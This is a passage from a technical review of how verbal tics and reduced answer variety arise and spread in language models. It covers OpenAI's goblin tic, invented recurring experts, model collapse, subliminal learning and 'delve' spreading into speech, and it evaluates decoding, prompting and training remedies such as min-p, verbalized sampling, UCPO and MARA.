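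A bigger increase came with GPT-5.4 a few months later. Users reported lines such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). This time OpenAI looked at where the creatures appeared. ChatGPT offered several personalities, each with a standing instruction about tone. In the "Nerdy" personality, the model was instructed to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

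The instruction explains part of this, since a model told to be playful will use odder metaphors. But mentions of goblins had also become more common from release to release, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model gave to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

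That reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was in the context. But as creature words became more common during training in answers with the instruction, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it. For example, if they tripled from appearing in 3% of answers with the instruction to 9%, they might have gone from 0.04% to 0.12% of answers without it. This can happen because the same weights produce both kinds of answer.

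OpenAI then searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. It also identified "raccoon," "troll," "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

### Five steps, unevenly supported

OpenAI's explanation joins these findings into a feedback loop with five steps.

| Step | Evidence in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Training rewards a playful style | OpenAI designed the reward for this purpose |
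| Some rewarded answers contain the tic | The reward favoured creature words in 76.2% of datasets |
| The tic becomes more common in sampled answers | Mentions rose during training, with and without the Nerdy instruction |
| Sampled answers become fine-tuning examples | Creature words were in GPT-5.5's SFT data |
| The model produces the tic more readily | No experiment isolates this effect |

The comparison of scores is good evidence that answers with creature words tended to get higher rewards. It is weaker evidence that the words themselves raised the reward, because an answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word in the same answers and scoring them again would show whether the word itself mattered. The distinction may make little difference in training, since an update raises the probability of the whole rewarded answer,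 including every word it contains.

The claim that the habit passed between models depends on the last two steps. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 did even outside that personality. Fine-tuning on earlier models' answers could explain this. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the reward that favoured goblins may have affected GPT-5.5 directly. OpenAI could test the two explanations by training the model with and without creature words in its fine-tuning examples, but it reports no such experiment. It has therefore made a good case that a reward spread the habit within a model, and a plausible case that reusing outputs strengthened it.

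### After the clean-up

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop did not require a change to the weights, because total mentions would have fallen by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users had started seeing goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing the creature words. This came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees noticed that it mentioned goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against this. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. Such an instruction changes the model's context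 but not its weights, so the tendency remains. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for Codex users who wanted the model to mention goblins again.

Its account gives no figures from after the clean-up, and searches found no later goblin count. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of any tic in the newest models.

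The nearest substitute is the marketing firm Graphite's count of other tics. Druck's *AI Tells* (2026) compared text by recent models with writing from before ChatGPT. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers did, and well-known signs of AI writing 29% less often. But statements of what something is *not* appeared 12 times as often in its text. According to Punto Informatico's *Come riconoscere un testo scritto dall'AI, lo studio di Graphite*, Druck thinks developers remove the most conspicuous tics while new ones appear, so the total stays about the same. The models wrote their articles from summaries of the human ones, which may explain some of the differences.

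The October update of Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) found that word choice had moved closer to human writing across successive versions of Claude and further from it across successive versions of GPT.

### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

Names are easier to trace than metaphors. *The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) describes an earlier investigation of models fine-tuned on synthetic text. The researchers used the models' output probabilities to recover what fine-tuning had added, and they repeatedly found an invented expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez in five unrelated subject areas. Claude Sonnet had written the training text and used her as its default expert. The transfer is more direct here than in the goblin case, because nothing about the five subjects explains why the same woman would appear in all of them.

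Brzozowski and Chung asked nine versions of Claude for an invented expert, 30 times each, and found that the name Elena Rodriguez had disappeared by the autumn of 2025. Its replacement, Elena Vasquez, appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers but only 6% of Sonnet 4.6's, or about two answers out of 30. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the decline to deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but a change in the training data could have caused it unintentionally.

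The invented experts have spread across the web. Elena Vasquez often appears with a colleague, Marcus Chen. The two are volcano experts on one site and thriller heroes on others. On Zenodo, a research repository that CERN runs, Brzozowski and Chung found 1,655 records listed as published in journals that don't exist. Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers.

Later models could learn her name from these pages. The versions of Claude tested so far used it less and less, so other changes outweighed any such influence. But nearly all the Zenodo records date from March and April 2026, too late to have affected those versions.

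### Every model trained on the last

A habit that passes once might fade or build up over many generations. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that when each model trains on its predecessor's output, performance gets worse with every cycle until the model is useless. This is called model collapse, which is easy to confuse with mode collapse, the narrowness of a single model's answers.

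*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that add up over generations of models. Each model is trained on only a finite sample of text, can represent only some distributions, and learns even those imperfectly.

Training on a finite sample is enough to change how often a joke appears from one model to the next. Suppose a joke has a probability of 1% and each model trains on 100 jokes by its predecessor. The chance that this joke is missing from the sample is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If each model copies its sample's proportions exactly, no later model will tell the missing joke. A joke that happens to come up more often than expected starts the next generation with a higher probability, so this process passes the test for feedback, even though no joke's probability rises on average.

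Variety still shrinks. With n samples per generation, the probability that two randomly drawn jokes differ is multiplied each time by 1 − 1/n on average. With 100 samples, this probability halves in 69 generations, but with a million, halving takes almost 700,000. So in large training sets, sampling error mainly puts very rare answers at risk of disappearing. Low-temperature decoding reduces variety much faster because each generation produces the most common answers even more often than the data it learned from.

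### Keeping the original data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. They argued that the error stays bounded if developers keep the original human text and add each generation's output to it.

A toy calculation shows why. Suppose each model learns a single number, the average length of a sentence, from batches of equal size, and that people wrote the first batch. If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds its own random error to what it inherited. After G batches the variance of the error is G times what it was for the first model. If all the batches stay in the training set, the newest is only one part in G and can shift the average by only a G-th of its own error. The variance is then

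1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²

times the first model's, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

Models can also err in a consistent direction. Suppose post-training makes every model write sentences one word longer than those it learned from. If each new batch of text replaces the old data, the average grows by one word per generation. If the batches accumulate, the total growth is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/G, which increases slowly but without limit. The table gives the results after ten batches. In its second row, each new batch is 1% fresh human text.

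| Training text | Variance of random error (first model = 1) | Growth in sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Latest batch, all synthetic | 10 | 9 words |
| Latest batch, 1% human | 9.2 | 8.6 words |
| All batches, only the first human | 1.55 | 1.9 words |
| All batches, every one human | 0.1 | none |

Much of the dispute arises because researchers compare different rows. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued that accumulation is far better than replacement, and it is. But ten mostly synthetic batches still left the variance above its starting value, whereas ten batches of human text would have cut it to a tenth. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* defines collapse as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, so by its definition a model can have collapsed even if its error has levelled off.

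Published results are similarly divided. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which the error levels off under a version of accumulation, another in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays collapse. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a thesis, proves that full replacement leads to collapse for normal distributions, and adds that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. In the toy calculation, 1% real data does stop the variance from growing forever, but the variance levels off at about 50 times its starting value.

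By 2026 few researchers seem to dispute that replacing all human training text with model output is harmful. It is still unclear how much human text is enough when its share keeps falling. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates this by adding some fresh human text and a growing amount of synthetic text in each round, and counts the rounds until performance drops below a threshold. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* cites a proof that training stays stable if the share of real data is high enough.

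For a verbal tic, the last column of the table matters more than the variance. A reward that favours goblins pushes in the same direction each time, and keeping old text in the training set slows such a push without removing it. (The toy leaves out filtering, which is how OpenAI tried to remove it.)

### Cats in a list of numbers

A habit can apparently pass from one model to another even when every word related to it has been filtered out of the training data. Cloud and colleagues described a case of this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then named cats more often than before.

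The effect depended on the teacher and the student sharing a starting model. A linear model shows why that could matter. Suppose that for an input x the student's output is w·x and the teacher's is (w + d)·x, where w is the student's weights and d is a small change that includes the preference for cats. One training step that brings the student's output for x closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by η(d·x)x, where η is the step size. The dot product of this change and d is η(d·x)², which can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject never moves the student's weights away from the teacher's. If the two started as different models, d would consist mostly of differences that have nothing to do with cats.

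The argument doesn't establish how large the effect is or whether a particular preference will transfer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that both depend heavily on the preference, the model and the training setup. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, whose size is set by a number called the rank. The researchers trained each student on 10,000 number sequences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, while the preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect weakened at higher ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It did not appear in Llama 3.1.

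The standing instruction mattered just as much. Before training, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training at the best LoRA rank on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same default instruction as the training, which begins "You are Qwen". When the test used no instruction, the trained model mentioned wolves in 12.9%. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

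Calling this an artifact may go too far, since many developers use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public. But a preference that nearly vanishes when the instruction changes is a poor model for a tic that appears across ChatGPT. A hidden channel also isn't needed to explain the goblins, because the words appeared in the fine-tuning data and could be found by searching it.

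### From chatbots to people and back

Chatbots also influence the people whose writing later models learn from. The usual example is "delve", which early versions of ChatGPT used unusually often. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) reports that "delve into" appeared between 1.47 and 1.69 times per million words in the NOW corpus, a collection of online news, from 2018 to 2022. The rate rose to 4.68 in 2023 and was 4.38 in 2024.

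Chatbots produced some of that text. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate, based on over 15 million biomedical abstracts, that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. A rise in a word's written use therefore isn't enough to show that people have adopted it, but a later model trained on the text will learn from it whether a person or a chatbot chose the word.

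Unscripted speech is a better test of adoption. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes that a classifier labelled as spontaneous. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. The increase was about 30% in education and business, though the statistical support was weaker for education. In sports podcasts, use of the word declined slightly.

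Of the 36 words that ChatGPT preferred most strongly, 28 became more common in the science podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically credible amount. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, they found no such rise. This partly answers the objection that chatbots overuse words that were already becoming fashionable. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), a separate study of spoken English, treats that as possible. It found a weaker change in speech than in writing and warns that no one knows how people would have talked without ChatGPT. A constructed comparison reduces this problem but can't remove it, because podcasters' interests also changed after 2022.

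An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows more directly that people can pick up a chatbot's words. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that secretly used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The researchers chose the words at random, so the chatbot must have caused the difference, but a single session doesn't show that the effect lasts beyond the day.

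Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer be an independent safeguard against model collapse. That is true in principle, but the measured changes are small. When a rare word becomes 50% more common, the text that a model trains on barely changes.

People can also start avoiding a word. The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, as the word became known as a sign of AI writing. It later fell to 15% below the comparison level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention, and their use stayed elevated.

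The loop would be complete if a later model used a word more because people had picked it up from an earlier one. But GPT-5 uses "delve" much less than the early GPT models did, even though the word had become more common online by 2024. For this word, whatever OpenAI changed in training seems to have outweighed any effect of its spread online.

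## What breaks these patterns?

Besides filtering training data, as OpenAI did with the goblins, researchers have tried changing how a program picks tokens, how users word requests and how developers train models. Some of these methods stop loops within a reply, while others make separate replies more varied.

### Penalizing repeated tokens

The simplest remedy for the context loop is a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared. In the version that Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019, the decoding program computes the probability of token i as

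P(i) ∝ exp(x_i / (T θ_i)),

where x_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. The number θ_i is 1 for a new token and a fixed value such as 1.2 for one that has already appeared. Dividing a negative logit would raise it, so common implementations multiply negative logits by the penalty instead.

Suppose a model is drafting a rental contract, and its candidates for the next word are "tenant", "renter" and "lodger", with logits of 4, 3 and 2. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. If only "tenant" has appeared before, a repetition penalty of 1.2 lowers its probability to about 50%. A penalty of 1.5 lowers it to 34%, and greedy decoding then selects "renter", although a contract should keep using its defined term.

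The penalty also falls on correct repeats because it depends only on whether a token has already appeared. The decimal expansion of 1/7 is 0.142857142857…, with the same six digits repeating forever. After the first six, a penalty on repeated digits would push the model towards 3, 6 and 9, which never appear in the expansion.

Another drawback of dividing logits is that the penalty's effect depends on their absolute values, while the original probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Adding 10 to all three logits in the contract example would leave the original probabilities unchanged, but the same penalty of 1.2 would then lower the probability of "tenant" to 16% instead of 50%.

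Subtracting a fixed amount for each earlier occurrence avoids this problem. If a looping token leads its nearest rival by 6 and the program subtracts 0.5 per occurrence, the lead disappears after 12 copies. Self-reinforcement levels off while the penalty keeps growing, so the penalty eventually outweighs it. However, the penalty also affects common words such as "the", which can occur 12 times within a page. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang reduce this side effect by ignoring tokens that appeared far back in the text.

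### More randomness

Reasoning models loop less at higher temperatures. Pipis and colleagues found that looping largely disappeared as they raised the temperature towards 1, but the two OpenThinker3 students still wrote much longer answers than their teacher, QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues call raising the temperature a stopgap, because it helps a model leave a loop without correcting what the model failed to learn.

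Their example of a hard step shows the limit of raising the temperature. The student gives the right step a probability of only 0.14, compared with the teacher's 0.7. If every other step leads back to the same choice, the student needs about seven tries on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 1.4 for the teacher. Even an infinite temperature, which makes all six options (the right step, four wrong ones and the easy step back) equally likely, only reduces the student's average to six. When the student's errors were small, as in the maps where it only had to try the branches in turn, its walks at high temperatures were about as long as the teacher's.

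Raising the temperature is less effective against numerical loops, in which a model repeats digits. Duan and colleagues found that these loops persisted at a temperature of 1. They also point out that developers often prefer low temperatures for precise reasoning, and that raising the temperature can reduce accuracy.

For stories, too, more randomness helps only up to a point. Springer and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1 on models they had fine-tuned in the standard way. Higher temperatures made the stories worse, as judged by a language model, and beyond some point stopped adding variety.

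Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable. At each step, the program discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.1, the cutoff is 9% when the most likely token has a probability of 90%, but 2% when it has a probability of 20%. This lets the model choose from more tokens when many continuations are plausible. At any fixed temperature, discarding tokens can only narrow the next choice, so any gain in variety must come from being able to raise the temperature further.

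Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p in a 2025 paper and claimed that it improves both quality and variety. A critique led by Rylan Schaeffer disputed this the same year. Schaeffer later led the reanalysis of *Artificial Hivemind*, which summarizes the objections. The original human evaluation of min-p left out a third of the scores collected and misdescribed comments from raters, who had favoured an ordinary sampler more often than min-p. Reanalysing the scores showed no advantage for min-p in quality, variety or the balance between them. The min-p researchers then added a second human study, which they read as confirming their claim, but Schaeffer and colleagues found no advantage there either.

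The critics used the min-p researchers' own data, so their objection is hard to dismiss. But failing to find an advantage in two human studies doesn't prove that min-p never helps.

### A warning before the loop

Before a model enters a statement loop, in which it repeats whole sentences, it keeps returning to the same ideas. Duan and colleagues use this as a warning that a loop is about to start. They first trained a classifier to distinguish looping sentences from normal ones by the model's internal activity. It was right more than 99% of the time, but that figure is for loops already under way.

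To predict a loop, the program gives each new sentence a score x_i from the classifier and keeps a running total,

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − r),

where r is the average score in normal reasoning. One high score adds little, but a run of them builds up. With r at 0.5, scores of 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2 give totals of 0, 0.4, 1.0 and 1.7. The program raises an alarm only if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

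Across eight models, the alarm caught 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the exact repetition began. It also went off in 24% to 34% of the answers that did not loop. Without the requirement that the total stay high, it caught more loops, but false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%.

About half of the test answers contained loops, which is far more than in ordinary use. For one of the distilled Qwen models, the alarm caught 74% of loops and went off in 24% of normal answers. If only 50 of 1,000 answers looped, an alarm with those rates would catch 37 of them but also go off in 228 of the other 950, so only about one alarm in seven would be correct. This may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a check that takes little compute, but not if it ends the answer. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models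 don't have.

### Training a model not to copy

Unlikelihood training, an older method that Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the weights so that the model copies less. It adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p) for a token that has already appeared and should not come next, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 0.11 when p is 0.1 and 2.3 when p is 0.9, so training mainly suppresses high-probability repeats.

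*Learning to Break the Loop*, the 2022 paper that measured self-reinforcement by pasting copies of a sentence into the context, also introduced DITTO. This method uses similar artificial passages to train a model to give each copy a set fraction of the probability it gave the previous one, so that repetition makes another copy less likely. DITTO and unlikelihood training both act on repeated tokens, so they may not help much when a reasoning model keeps restating an idea in new words.

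### Several answers at once

Verbalized sampling gets more varied answers from an already trained assistant by changing the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. The prompt can also ask for unlikely answers, such as those with probabilities below 0.10.

Zhang and colleagues, who trace mode collapse to raters' preference for typical text, argue that a model can favor typical replies equally strongly for every prompt and still give varied answers to some. A model asked for one joke gives the most typical joke, but when it is asked for a distribution of jokes, the most typical reply is a whole distribution, which may resemble what the model learned in pretraining.

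In a test using the names of US states, models asked directly for a state kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. The probabilities Claude Sonnet 4 gave for each state, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often the state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. But these numbers are text the model writes, not measurements of its actual probabilities, and it could also produce them from information about which states are large.

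Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests for poems, stories and jokes, measured with embeddings. Zhang and colleagues also had people rate pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Five per request | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
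| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the gain came from asking for several at once, and asking for probabilities added little. For stories, asking for several without probabilities made almost no difference, so the request for probabilities seems to matter there.

In a list, the model can also avoid repeating itself, because each answer enters the context before it writes the next. This makes the score harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers to each prompt, which takes six requests for five answers. If a model gave the same five jokes every time, and those jokes were completely different from one another, only 75 of the 435 possible pairs would match. The answers would look very varied, even though a user who asked again would get nothing new.

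A test with factual lists is more informative about coverage. It used 40 questions such as "Name a US state", each with at least 20 right answers, and collected 100 answers per question. Verbalized sampling covered more of the right answers than direct requests or plain lists, and nearly all its answers were still correct.

The human raters judged only variety, and Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge quality. By its ratings, the basic version of the method made answers somewhat worse, especially in smaller models. Versions that asked the model to reason first, or to give further batches in the same conversation, avoided this in larger models and sometimes improved quality. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. The main drawback is that the model has to generate five answers even when someone wants only one, and asking for too many at once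 makes them worse.

Verbalized sampling can also reduce narrowness in the loop where models train on model-written data. Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in several ways to write 1,000 competition mathematics problems, had another model write the solutions, and fine-tuned three small models on each set. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% before fine-tuning. It fell to 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with problems requested as plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

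### Asking for something unusual

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rewording a request is enough to break the pattern, using the same 15 models and 12 topics as their reanalysis. They chose five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about time" in advance. One asked for an original metaphor without clichés, another told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to think of the metaphor most models would produce and then take a different approach.

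All five wordings increased variety on most of the measures. With the poet wording, the effective rank of a model's answers rose from 17.4 to 28.9. Effective rank is roughly the number of separate directions in which the answers' embeddings spread out. For all 15 models' answers pooled together, effective rank rose from 43.7 to 120.2. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the wording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

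More directions in an embedding don't necessarily mean more ideas. Metaphors about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics by average distance, yet among the most varied by effective rank. Most of them were about rivers, with small differences that pointed in many directions.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had a language model label the main idea in each answer. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest wordings. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that chance could easily explain. The share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20% to around 40%. Some of these may contain new ideas, while others may be too vague to have a clear one.

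The rewordings therefore make a model's default response less common, but it is uncertain whether they add new ideas. In *NoveltyBench*, an instruction to be novel helped only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the rewordings made the metaphors better or worse.

### Choosing the idea first

Springer and colleagues try to keep supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from narrowing a model's choice of ideas. Their method, annotation-anchored training, makes the idea part of the text.

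During pretraining, each chunk of a document comes after a list of tags that describe it, such as its topic, location and characters. The model learns to predict both the tags and the text. The fine-tuning examples also have tags, but they don't count toward the loss, so the model learns to write an answer that fits the tags without learning how often each tag appears in those examples. When answering a user, the model first writes its own hidden tags, then the answer.

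The table shows the entropy of the models' stories. The last column shows how much of the gap between the base model and ordinary SFT the method closed.

| Weights | Base model | Ordinary SFT | With annotations | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The models did about as well as ordinary ones on standard tests. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, for example, the largest scored 36.4%, compared with 35.4% after ordinary SFT. When the fine-tuning stories covered a limited set of topics, the annotated model's output lost much less variety than that of the model trained with ordinary SFT.

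This method requires a new pretraining run. When Springer and colleagues added tags only during fine-tuning, the 1-billion-weight model reached 7.06, well short of 7.67. Another language model also has to tag the pretraining text, and the tags leave less room for the text itself.

The quality of the stories is less certain than their variety. Springer and colleagues report more variety at the same judged quality, but the same model wrote the tags, labelled the stories and judged their quality. One of their examples begins "Once upon a time" and then describes a soaring crime rate and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field". The models that generated the stories are also tiny compared with commercial assistants, so it is unclear how the method would work on larger models.

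### Sharing the reward among correct answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, one way to stop a single correct answer from crowding out the others is to weaken or replace the KL penalty, which limits the model's distance from a reference model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have overlooked other ways of measuring that distance as a remedy for falling pass@k. According to *SAGE* (2026), weakening or replacing the penalty can widen the range of problems a model solves, but weakening it often makes training unstable or lowers the success rate of single attempts.

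Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), the method of Lochab and colleagues, acts on the correct answers directly. It changes GRPO, the usual method, to maximize

ln Z − τ KL(u‖q),

where Z is the total probability of correct answers and q is how the model divides that probability among them. The uniform distribution u gives every correct answer the same share, and τ sets how strongly training pulls q towards it.

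Suppose a group of samples contains three copies of correct answer A and one of correct answer B, and A is three times as likely as B. In GRPO, A receives three-quarters of the total upward push and B receives one quarter. UCPO keeps the total the same but shifts some of A's share to B. With τ at 0.5, A gets 62.5% and B gets 37.5%, and with τ at 1, they get half each.

The table gives average results on five sets of mathematics problems, in per cent. Its last column is the best pass@64 among the five other methods for preserving variety that Lochab and colleagues tested.

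| Model | Pass@1: GRPO | Pass@1: UCPO | Pass@64: GRPO | Pass@64: UCPO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 72.4 |

UCPO improved pass@64 in all three models and clearly lowered pass@1 only in the smallest. But it beat the best alternative by less than one point in each model.

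The headline result is a gain of up to 10 points in pass@64 on AIME24, the problems from the 2024 AIME contest. That gain came from the distilled 7-billion-weight model, which rose from 70% to 80%. Qwen2.5 gained more, rising from 43.3% to 56.7%. AIME24 has 30 problems, so the gains amount to only three and four more problems solved. An existing method that rewards the model more where it is uncertain did as well on the distilled model and better on Qwen2.5, where it reached 60%.

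The equations in correct solutions are better evidence that UCPO preserves variety. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of equations in each correct solution that did not appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. The average was 21.5% with UCPO, 18.2% with GRPO and 18.1% with the method that rewards uncertainty.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards instead, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks a good answer z that the reference model produces often, then raises the reward of every rarer good answer y to

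R′(y) = R(z) + β ln(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)),

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and π_ref is the reference model. Putting R′ into the formula for the best distribution gives y exactly the same probability as z. If the reference model produces z 15 times as often as y, and β is 0.1, y needs a bonus of only 0.27. At a β of 0.001, the bonus is 0.0027, because under so weak a penalty even tiny differences in reward have large effects. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

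MARA corrects the distribution that is optimal under a KL penalty. UCPO changes how training without a KL penalty divides reinforcement among answers, without sampling more answers than GRPO does. Neither method can reinforce a correct answer that the model never samples. They can also count different wordings of the same idea as different ideas. If a problem has 19 wordings of one proof and one wording of another, a model that gives all 20 the same probability will still use the first proof 95% of the time.

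### Prompting or retraining?

Researchers disagree about how much changing the prompt can help. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras conclude from their work on Olmo 3 that changes at inference time, when the model is in use, can't restore the lost variety on their own. *Artificial Hivemind* also calls for changes to training, after finding that models' answers were still very similar with min-p sampling.

Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampler is not evidence about other methods, especially if that sampler never increased variety. *Artificial Hivemind* also didn't show that any change to training would work. The first point also applies to the Olmo 3 experiment, which removed the written reasoning before the answer. That is very different from asking for five answers or an unexpected metaphor.

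The two sides partly measured different things. Karouzos and colleagues measured how varied a model's separate replies to the same prompt were, whereas the prompting experiments changed the prompt. A model can choose a river 99% of the time when asked for a metaphor about time, and much less often when asked to avoid clichés. The habit remains in its weights, so the next person who asks without that instruction will probably get a river. In that sense Karouzos and colleagues are right, but their result doesn't show that the model has lost the other metaphors.

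Zhang and colleagues estimated how much variety a prompt can restore to poems by Tülu 3. The 70-billion-weight base model scored 45.4% on their measure. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after preference training. With verbalized sampling, the preference-trained model scored about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's score. The prompt recovered a little over half of the variety that post-training had removed.

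This fits the results of Springer and colleagues, who found that released assistants prompted for more varied stories still produced less variety than their base models. So the claim that inference-time changes are not enough holds for restoring all of the base model's variety, at least for these tasks and prompts, but prompting can still help considerably.

Restoring all of a base model's variety may not be desirable, since some of it consists of poor or irrelevant answers. The factual lists are the best evidence that prompting can bring back good answers, because someone can check them, whereas poems and metaphors are harder to judge. Researchers could settle more of the dispute by trying verbalized sampling on every stage of Olmo 3, counting the ideas, and having people rate the answers without knowing which prompt produced them.

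Annotation-anchored training suggests that the benefits of retraining can depend partly on how the model is prompted. When Springer and colleagues had their 2.5-billion-parameter model write stories without first generating tags, the stories' entropy fell from 8.30 to 7.01, only slightly above the 6.88 of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The training had preserved a wider range of ideas, but the stories reflected it only when the model selected an idea before writing.

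Remedies also differ in who can apply them. A user can try a new prompt today, and a company can add one to its product so that users don't have to. Only those who can train a model can change its default answer to a plain request.

### When one answer is enough

For many requests, users want the same answer every time. A nurse who asks twice for the maximum dose of a drug should get the same number, and a program that reads a model's output may need a consistent format. Zhang and colleagues report that verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, did not reduce factual accuracy in their tests, but the method is of little use when a question has only one correct answer, such as the capital of France.

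The training methods can make this distinction more precisely. UCPO spreads probability only among answers that the checker accepts. Springer and colleagues recommend tags for choices that the prompt leaves open. For a mathematics problem, a tag could name the proof strategy but not the final answer.
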